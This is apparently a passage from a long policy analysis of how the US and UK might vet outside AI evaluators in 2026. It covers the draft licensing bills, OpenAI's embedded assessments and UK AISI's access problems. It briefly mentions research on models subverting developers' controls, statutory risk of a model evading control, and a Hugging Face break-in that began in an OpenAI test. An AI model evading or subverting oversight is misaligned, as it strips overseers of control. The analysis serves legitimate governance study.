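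The external assessment comes closer to a national expectation of outside auditing than anything in the June order. But the developer commissions the assessor, and the reported terms include no criteria for an assessor's independence or competence. If Vantry signed and then hired the most lenient firm it could find, it could claim to have kept its word, and officials would struggle to contradict it without a standard to cite. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

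In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches among the force's subjects. The force could recommend a vetting scheme, but an agency or a legislature would have to set it up.

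On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as far as the law permits. As a result, CAISI became CAISSI, but the statutes behind the center's work did not change. According to TechRadar, the order applies to communications and non-statutory documents, and for now it defines the new term as the same technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence.

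Under its new name, the center lists among its tasks voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It does not list accrediting anyone or compelling access. Agreements with evaluators could still give firms like Calder a modest relationship with the center. Before the renaming, NIST announced that CAISI had signed a cooperative research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit that worked on secure enclaves with UK AISI. Calder could seek a similar agreement, though it would still need Vantry's consent to test Vantry's model.

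The Associated Press also reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that staff will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the administration or its allies in the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could give the center more influence and perhaps more money, which is plausible, given how little influence it had in June.

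For a body that might vet evaluators, though, the loss of independence would probably outweigh the gain in influence. Accreditors have to show that they are impartial, and a developer or evaluator that lost a decision would have good reason to ask whether the White House had intervened. An informal reporting line leaves few records, which makes that question harder to answer.

### The assessors OpenAI chose

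Companies have meanwhile begun to choose their own evaluators. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that evaluators would want such access because tests on a finished model shortly before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

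On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord. OpenAI selected the assessors and negotiated the terms with each, and no public body vetted them.

Apollo Research and METR will get more access to OpenAI than outside evaluators usually do. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside the company for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and may set its own priorities for that work.

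Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the limits on outside evaluators. Transluce has six weeks of access to a handful of models, including their unedited reasoning. OpenAI must approve each member of its team and decides whether to grant any further access. OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

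Some of the terms protect the assessors. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, takes no payment from OpenAI, and will publish which access requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo can publicly explain how redactions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Critics think the limits matter more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's internal messages. The same article, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reports that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly walking back Altman's promise. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI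 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Goodfire's researchers will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly declined. These links don't make Goodfire's findings unreliable, but the European Commission would have to examine the firm's links with developers before appointing it as an expert. Under the accord, OpenAI makes that judgement and has its own protocol on conflicts of interest.

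OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. However, the AI Evaluator Forum has published a private standard, AEF-1, that a government body could build on, and Transluce will document its working conditions under it. A government body could adopt or improve such a standard, then check evaluators and the terms developers offer them against it. Neither the accord nor the June order gives CAISSI that job.

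### Whether executive leverage is enough

The events of 2026 give some support to the view that the US government doesn't need a statute. One letter took two models off the market, and a request held back another. The accord gave OpenAI a reason to admit assessors within seven weeks. Over the same period the European Commission, with legal powers to test models and fine developers, had publicly done no more than ask questions. Officials who act by letter can also change the terms quickly when they find a mistake, as Lutnick did for some users of Mythos 5.

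That leverage rests on a disputed reading of export law. If a court rules that using a model remotely is not an export, the government will lose both its restriction on Anthropic and the basis for Kessler's warning to other developers. The government also loses leverage if its officials change their minds. According to Transformer, the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff pressed Commerce to help reopen access to Anthropic's models. A president can revoke an order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's. Officials can also use their influence to reduce testing. The White House reportedly asked developers to withhold models from UK testers.

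Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether officials use the leverage fairly. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies rather than public rules that apply to everyone. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling the company out. Commerce could have addressed that suspicion by publishing its reasons.

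Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Kessler thinks more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. That may be true in general, but with a public rule, the next developer would at least have known what it had to do to avoid a letter.

Officials can restrict a model or obtain a company's promise without deciding who is competent to test it, which is a problem for outside evaluators. Officials could make that decision without Congress. NIST could open its accreditation programme to AI evaluators, and CAISI already has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. Agencies could prefer models that an accredited firm had tested, and the White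 House could press the accord's signatories to hire only such firms. Calder might gain real business from that. But if accreditation took two years to earn, as it might in a new NIST field, Calder would risk officials no longer wanting it by then.

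## 2026: US bills to license evaluators, and the states that legislated first

Two days after President Trump signed his June order on frontier models, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that would create a federal licence for firms that audit AI developers. It would also establish the center (still called CAISI at the time) in statute and let it decide whose audits count. Later that month the House Science Committee published a bill that would also establish the center in statute, but without the power to regulate anyone. Congress has passed neither. Some states have passed their own laws, and California's cover the recognition of auditors.

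### A federal licence for auditors

Section 102 of the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the center and three more months to appoint a director. CAISI already does, or could do, most of the director's 27 listed duties, such as writing voluntary guidelines and testing American and foreign systems. The main new duty is to license outside bodies that audit AI developers, which the draft calls independent verification organizations (IVOs). The director would set their qualifications, standards of practice and conflict-of-interest rules, review their reports, refer matters to the Attorney General, and suspend or revoke licenses.

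Section 112 would make the licence valuable by requiring every "large frontier developer" to retain a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The term covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earned over $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Vantry, the fictional developer with a turnover of €2 billion, would qualify if its model were large enough. The scheme looks like the milder kind of licensing, so Calder, the fictional testing firm, could presumably keep doing other tests without a licence.

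The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework and the Act's rules. It would also judge whether the developer's precautions reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

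The first job is ordinary auditing, but the second is much harder because Calder would have to weigh the risk of a hacking disaster against everything useful the model might do, from drug research to office work. A firm that tests hacking skills has no special knowledge of those benefits. Two honest auditors could disagree widely. The definition also allows a very useful model to carry a lot of risk.

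### What Calder would have to show

Calder would have to submit a plan with its application, setting out its benchmarks and methods for both jobs, how it would prescribe corrective action and check that the developer had taken it, and how it would keep its methods up to date. Before granting a licence, the director would have to find that Calder had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry, and that every element of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models Calder audits reach the acceptable level for each category of catastrophic risk. Expert panels on particular risks could advise the director.

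The requirement to cover each category would make it hard for specialist firms to qualify. UKAS could accredit Calder for a single hacking test, as could NIST's laboratory programme if it began accrediting in this field. Under the draft, Calder's fifteen people would also have to assess weapons risks and loss of control. They would probably need to merge with another firm or hire subcontractors, if the center's rules allowed that. A large consultancy could assemble such a team more easily, though it might know less about testing frontier models.

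The director is also supposed to find that the plan is adequate to "ensure" that audited models are acceptably safe. An auditor can't ensure that, because the developer builds the model and chooses its safeguards. The finding therefore depends partly on what Calder's clients do, whereas an accreditor judges only the laboratory's own work.

The draft leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the center. The center's regulations would have to require IVOs to report their funding and revenue, and to review their staff and leadership for ties to the industry. The draft does not stop a developer from choosing its auditor, and the word "retain" suggests that the developer would also pay. So a firm that must prove its independence from the AI industry would probably earn most of its income from that industry. Reporting this income would not make the firm less dependent on it.

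The timetable is also tight. The center might have no director for the first five months after enactment, which would leave seven months to propose licensing rules, take public comments, finish the rules and approve applicants before the first developers had to hire an auditor. NIST's laboratory programme took more than two years to open one field for weapons testing. If no firm had a licence in time, Vantry would be in breach through no fault of its own, because section 112 does not suspend the duty to hire an auditor in that case.

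The licensing scheme would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. If the first audits began on time, Calder could count on about two years of work. That is a short time to recover the cost of secure computers and new staff, so some competent firms might not apply.

### What a licensed firm could demand from a developer

The access clause in the June draft is stronger than anything in the executive orders or the White House Accord. A large developer would have to give its auditor, on request, timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and any other information reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer could impose security and confidentiality rules or limit access, but only if the restrictions were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The auditor would have to describe any material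 limitation in its report.

Under OpenAI's November terms, Transluce needs the company's permission for any further access. A licensed auditor could instead cite the statute. The clause is less precise than the EU's implementing regulation, which expressly covers a model's weights and hosting infrastructure. "Systems" would presumably include a model, but Calder and Vantry could argue for weeks about whether the audit requires access to the model's internal workings or just its replies.

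Refusing access would cost Vantry up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Two months of refusal could therefore cost about $60 million, close to the most it risks under the EU's AI Act. The Attorney General, or any state attorney general who had opted in to the scheme, could also ask a court to order Vantry to comply.

Calder could use this power only for an audit that the Act requires, so it would need a client as well as a licence.

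The center would get less access than the private firms it licensed. The bill would require Vantry to give those firms access, but no clause obliges it to let the center's own staff test the model. The center's director could read the unredacted audit report and the supporting material, and could order an extra audit to reproduce a finding or follow up a safety incident. For its own assessments, the center would use public or voluntarily provided information and the auditors' reports.

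An unfavourable audit report would have limited legal effect. Vantry would have 30 days to send the director a summary of the findings, its response, and the auditor's signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. Within another 14 days it would have to tell the auditor what corrective action it had taken, if any. Section 112 penalises a developer for not hiring an auditor, refusing access, failing to report or keep records, and misreporting, but not for ignoring a recommendation. An auditor must alert prosecutors within seven days if a developer's breach of the section poses an imminent catastrophic risk. If Vantry had completed all the required paperwork but its model was still dangerous, it isn't clear that there would be a breach to report.

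One drafting problem could weaken enforcement further. If a developer or evaluator gives the center information under the list of duties, section 102 bars any government from using it to regulate that organisation's activity. Those duties include the licensing scheme, under which the center refers matters for enforcement, so Vantry could argue that prosecutors may not use the reports it files. The Attorney General would reply that Vantry files them under section 112, which clearly anticipates enforcement. That seems the better reading, but adding a clarifying sentence to the bill would avoid the dispute.

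### Losing the licence

The center's regulations would have to list findings that require the director to revoke a licence. Several are conventional, such as a misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan, or a change that compromises the firm's independence. The director would also have to revoke the licence if new technology made the firm's methods obsolete, or if models the firm had verified failed to reach the acceptable level of mitigation.

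That last ground makes auditors answer for results, which might deter lenient firms but could also penalise honest ones. If Calder learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell the director. Under a literal reading of the ground, Calder could then lose its licence because its own report showed that a model it had verified had fallen short. This gives firms a reason to be slow to notice problems. The regulations should distinguish a careless audit from a careful one whose findings later stopped being true, though the draft leaves little room to do so.

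Nobody could sue a licensed IVO for losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had audited, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed its obligations and the director's rules would not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A company that lost $1 billion in a cyberattack could not recover it from the auditor, even if the auditor had lied in its report. The draft takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a public health statute, and one passage still refers to a "covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the claimant.

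Some protection is defensible, because a fifteen-person firm could not insure itself against a disaster of that size and might refuse the work without protection. But immunity would remove an important reason for auditors to be careful and leave the center's oversight as the main check on them.

### The July bill

Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an Under Secretary would license and oversee IVOs. This official is presumably the Under Secretary of Commerce who also directs NIST, so the licensing power would sit one level above the center.

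The audit duty now applies only to "very large" developers. According to the bill-tracking service PRIA, that means companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, which would exclude Vantry. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office published a sponsor's argument that tying coverage to large research spending spares smaller companies needless red tape. But if only a handful of developers must buy audits, an IVO that loses one of them as a client may lose a large part of its income. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, monitor whether the market has enough IVOs.

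The July bill would also let the government act on a bad finding. According to BillTrack50, another tracking service, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating an order could bring civil penalties of up to $10 million and prison terms of up to ten years, according to PRIA. Had this been law in June, Commerce would have had a power designed for AI models and would not have needed to stretch export law to cover Anthropic's.

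Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because it licenses evaluators instead of writing technical standards into law. Capabilities and good practice change quickly, so a benchmark fixed by Congress in 2026 could soon be useless, whereas a licensed firm could update its tests. Fathom, which advocates independent verification, favors having competing firms work to one public standard and letting the government revoke a firm's licence if its work is inadequate.

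Competition might improve the tests, but it would also let developers look for the most lenient auditor. Fathom would address this by revoking auditors' licenses, which works well for failures that show up often and early. For catastrophic risks, the clearest evidence that an auditor was wrong might be the catastrophe itself, so the government would have to check auditors beforehand, for example by having a second firm repeat some audits. The June draft gave the center that power. It would be more useful than the threat of revocation, but using it properly would take technical staff.

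### Bills that would leave the center without powers

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, takes the opposite approach. It would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, which would set up a process for companies to enter voluntary agreements on classified or unclassified evaluations of their systems. The bill does not "confer upon the Director any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", and the section would expire five years after enactment.

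Under the bill, companies may sign agreements if they have a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate covered systems, so Calder could qualify in its own right. The director may also take any other action needed for the center's work, which might be enough to allow a voluntary list of competent evaluators. The bill would not prevent NIST from accrediting AI laboratories under its existing authority, because the denial of authority covers only the powers this section confers.

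The bill would bar the center from publishing a developer's information without the developer's consent, and would bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using it to regulate the related activity. This would address a gap in NIST's current AI statute, under which developers must rely on the terms of their agreements. The ban on regulatory use might also have complicated the action against Anthropic in June. If the case against Fable had rested on information that Anthropic gave the center voluntarily, Anthropic could have argued that Commerce was barred from using it. Commerce could have replied that the center's own test results are not information "provided" by the developer, and the bill does not settle the question.

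This protection probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but a center that finds a serious danger may be unable to pass the developer's information to an agency with the power to act on it. That tradeoff is reasonable for an institute that depends on goodwill, but it would be a poor one for a body that licenses auditors, because auditors' reports are supposed to have consequences.

The committee softened its text within a week. The 16 June version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) required the director to consult AI developers before publishing standards. The later version drops that requirement and requires the director to seek the views of small businesses, academics and non-profits. It also drops clauses stating that the bill gives no regulatory authority to any other agency, but still states that it gives none to the center. Both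 versions let the Commerce Secretary study whether the center needs more authority.

Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, have proposed S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Its center would help companies and agencies develop voluntary practices for assessing AI, using public or voluntarily provided information. The bill gives the director no new enforcement authority. Its section on the center has no end date, so the center could outlast the ones in the House bills.

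S. 3952 offers outside evaluators some support. NIST and the Energy Department would run a testbed programme that, among other aims, encourages a "third-party ecosystem". Calder might get computing power and methods from the programme. But only the company and the center would have access to anything the company has marked confidential. On a literal reading, this is stricter than NIST's existing research agreements, because the center could not show Vantry's material to Calder even if Vantry agreed.

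Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 8516, the American Leadership in AI Act, in April. The bill collects more than 20 earlier proposals into six titles.

| Bill | Who would approve evaluators | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | The center's director, by licence | Large developers hire a licensed auditor and give it access to records, staff and systems |
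| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | An Under Secretary, by licence | Very large developers undergo assessment by a licensed auditor |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 (June substitute) | No one | Nothing; testing agreements are voluntary |
| Future of AI Innovation Act, S. 3952 | No one | Nothing; the center relies on public or volunteered information |

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

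None of these bills had become law by early December, and they lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January. The FRONTIER Act has been with the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee since its introduction. The Science Committee advanced ten bipartisan AI bills in one session in the summer, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). H.R. 9363 may have been among them, but it would still need votes in both chambers. As of late November, H.R. 8516 had not had a markup, the session in which a committee amends and votes on a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026).

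Members sometimes attach stalled bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In November, the AI provisions that lawmakers were trying to add to it concerned chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills from which they were drawing language, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. These restrictions would not help the center or an outside evaluator.

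Lieu is seeking a different kind of compulsory power before January. His AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require companies with very expensive and profitable systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Like Commerce's letter to Anthropic, such an order would restrict a system without letting officials inspect it. The bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover a case like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal OpenAI test.

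The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers starting in January. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lieu, who will join the House leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

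The election makes a licensing law more likely but far from certain. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, and Democrats are well short of that. Trahan would lose a useful ally in Obernolte, because Republican senators and the President would more easily accept a bill with his name on it. Some incoming committee leaders have also lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

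### California, Illinois and New York

California has already legislated on who counts as an auditor. AB 1405 provides for the registration of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets evaluators choose to seek status as an IVO. The federal bills also use the term IVO, but their IVOs would hold a licence that a developer's legal duty depends on.

A register lets the public find out which firms are in business and gives the state someone to contact about a complaint, but a firm may be listed without anyone having checked its work. Recognised status is worth more if the state examines the applicant first. But it is voluntary, so Calder would seek it only if clients, insurers or courts gave it weight.

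In November 2026 California received advice to go further by licensing auditors and letting the state assign them to developers. Assignment would prevent Vantry from rewarding a lenient auditor with next year's contract, which neither the June draft nor the voting-machine scheme does. Vantry could still pay for the audit through a fee to the state, without gaining influence over the result.

Assignment also has drawbacks. Officials would have to know which firm suits which model, and a poor match would waste everyone's time. A developer would have to admit people it had not chosen to its most sensitive systems, so the state would need to check the auditors' security thoroughly. The state could also favour some firms over others, so it would need published criteria and a right of appeal. Even so, assignment seems to me the most useful of the state proposals, because it is the only one that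 changes the incentives of an auditor who already has a licence. It would work best with a legal duty to have an audit, since otherwise Vantry could avoid its assigned auditor by not requesting an audit.

Illinois has focused on developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, S.B. 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq. But "independent" can mean little unless a regulator defines it and checks that auditors meet the definition. California and Illinois have each addressed part of the problem, and a state that combined a licence with an audit duty would come close to the federal draft.

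New York's measure concerns a state testing centre. A public laboratory could build expertise and offer a second opinion on private audits, but, like CAISI, it would depend on developers' cooperation unless they had to let it examine their models. It would also compete for the same few specialists.

### Whether federal law should override the states

The June draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. It would not have affected general laws or rules about a model after its release. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft. They warned that the industry would use the provision in court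 against state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) quotes a clause against "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Illinois's audit duty is plainly that kind of obligation, though a court might have to decide whether "new" excludes laws already in force. California's measures might survive to the extent that they apply to auditors and not developers. The clause could therefore stop Illinois from requiring audits but still let California recognise auditors.

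Trahan's November outline would instead create a federal floor, so weaker state laws would give way and more protective ones would stand. Telling which law is more protective is easy when a state requires a yearly audit and federal law requires one every six months, but harder when a state requires fewer audits and assigns the auditor itself, because reasonable people could disagree about which rule protects the public better. Unless the bill named someone to decide, the courts would do so case by case.

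Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body, argued for one national standard at a conference on 1 December. He warned that conflicting rules and definitions cost small businesses most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is especially strong for evaluators, because if several states each set up a licence, a fifteen-person firm might have to prove its competence again in each one, under different rules about funding and methods. A federal center could also draw on classified knowledge about weapons, which state agencies mostly lack.

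Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, answered that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted, and that their experiments give Congress examples to follow. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed freeze. He accepts that catastrophic risks crossing state lines are a federal matter. His own AI safety bill died in the Utah Senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable".

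The White House has also tried to override state AI laws without Congress. A December 2025 order told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override some of those laws. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that neither the President nor an agency may cancel a state's law. At the December conference he suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them nationally.

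Butler's approach seems the best for accreditation. A national licence would spare evaluators repeated applications, and states could keep their audit duties and accept the federal licence as proof of competence. It would be much riskier for states to give up their own powers before a federal licence existed. The June draft's ban had no delayed start, while the first federal audits could come a year later, and both would expire on the same day.

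### Private accreditors

Some proposals would leave recognition to private bodies. One is a central clearinghouse between companies that need evaluations and the firms that carry them out. It is separate from the cybersecurity clearinghouse in Trump's June order, which deals with software vulnerabilities. A clearinghouse for evaluations could check an evaluator's security once for all its clients, agree standard terms of access, and keep results in a comparable form. Calder would save months of negotiation, and Vantry would deal with one trusted intermediary.

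The clearinghouse could start quickly and would need no Act. Its weakness is that developers would join by choice, and it would need their money or models to be useful. If Vantry disliked how the clearinghouse chose evaluators, Vantry could leave. The clearinghouse would then have to decide whether to relax its rules, and every other member would see what it did.

Another proposal is an industry standards body modelled on financial self-regulators such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private US body that writes rules for securities brokers, examines them and fines those who break the rules. An AI equivalent could set standards for audits and decide which evaluators meet them. Its staff would probably know the technology better than most officials, and it could change a standard in weeks.

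The comparison with finance offers limited support for a purely private body, because FINRA's authority depends on the federal government. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. A broker expelled from FINRA generally loses the right to do business with the public, whereas a developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could go on selling its models. Frontier developers are also far fewer than brokers, so two or three of them could dominate the body that sets standards for their auditors.

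Congress could copy the whole arrangement by making membership compulsory for large developers and putting the body under the center's supervision. The body would then have authority over its members, but the center would need rulemaking and enforcement powers to supervise it, and H.R. 9363 and S. 3952 both withhold those powers.

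## 2026: doubts over UK access and the case for a statute

Labour promised a British law on frontier AI two years before the American bills of 2026. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman in opposition, said a Labour government would replace the voluntary promises developers had made at Bletchley with a statutory code. According to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*, a company would have had to tell the government when it planned to develop a system above a certain level of capability, test the system under "independent oversight" and share the results.

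Kyle's code would have given officials test results but not the model itself, so the fictional developer Vantry could still have chosen what to test and how. He said the process would help UK AISI reassure the public that someone independent was scrutinising the work, which suggests he expected the institute to provide that scrutiny. Private evaluators such as the fictional testing firm Calder had no obvious part in the plan.

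### The bill that did not come

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech, in which a government announces its legislation, repeated the commitment. By September 2025 ministers had not published a bill or, it seems, even a consultation, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. The article also cites polling in which three-quarters of the public wanted the institute to have statutory powers and 96% wanted audits of powerful AI systems. Few people object to audits in the abstract, so the polling probably doesn't show how voters would weigh safety against lost investment, but it would be hard to attribute the delay to public opinion.

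In July 2025 an MP asked Kyle about statutory powers for the institute, and the government answered that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems. That makes sense for a recruitment tool or a medical chatbot. But the manifesto was about the few companies whose models underlie such products, and no existing British regulator has the power to examine those models before release.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. That autumn, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress on an AI bill under Burnham either.

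### A new home for the institute

In his first week Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed UK AISI since 2023. The government said it did so because technology policy belonged in every department rather than in one of its own. Ball (2026) reports in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that several of the abolished department's AI functions were to go to a new central department, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Burnham also promoted Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister for AI, to attend Cabinet without full membership.

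A prime minister can rearrange departments without an Act of Parliament. Ministers use Orders in Council, made in the King's name, to transfer any functions that statutes have given to particular ministers, but UK AISI had no such functions.

The institute now most likely sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, but the evidence is indirect. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons committee's letter to Narayan of 4 September, addresses him at both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The minister for cyber security is in a third department, for digital, culture, media and sport. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported on 11 September that ministers admitted parts of the old department still had no new home.

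On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, to press for a meeting it had requested in July. Nobody had confirmed the request until that week. If UK AISI had been running an accreditation scheme at the time, a firm that had lost its status might not have known which minister to complain to.

### The White House request and the letter on Mythos 5.1

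Until September, ministers had good reason to be pleased with voluntary access. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both of Anthropic's new models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. In August Narayan told Reuters that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. In the same interview, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, he said he would consider binding regulation if the voluntary arrangement stopped protecting the public.

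Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations. In a September letter to a parliamentary committee, de Zoete acknowledged that UK AISI did not have the model. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes his explanation that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access. He added that the institute talked to Anthropic and other companies every day and kept its long-standing arrangements to test their models.

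De Zoete also wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release. "Some" is much less than the "almost every" Narayan had claimed a month earlier. The letter is solid evidence that the institute lacked access to one important model, because the institute's director had nothing to gain by admitting it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit a model twice within a month, but other accounts identify only Mythos 5.1.

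On 24 September Politico reported a reason: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, neither named. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters report, adds that the White House and both companies did not immediately respond to its questions. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The evidence for the request therefore comes from three anonymous people, at least one from each government. That is fairly strong for a leak, but no named official in either country has confirmed it.

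The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cyber security. The unnamed American official wanted the government to make sure that US systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the official describing this as the policy for "every new frontier model". Only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which seems inconsistent with that policy unless American testers had finished with Astra first, as they may have. If so, British testers would still get each model under the policy, but only after the Americans.

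Anthropic likewise said in announcing Mythos 5.1 that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A late start still leaves the institute much less time to test. If Vantry plans to release a model in three weeks and the American review takes two, British testers have one week to find a problem and persuade Vantry to fix it.

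Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* later reported that the Trump administration had "blocked" access for testers outside the US. That is too strong for the September episode, since the reports describe a request and mention no legal order. But Commerce had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in June with a single letter, so refusing the request would have been risky for a developer.

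### What the minister announced on 12 October

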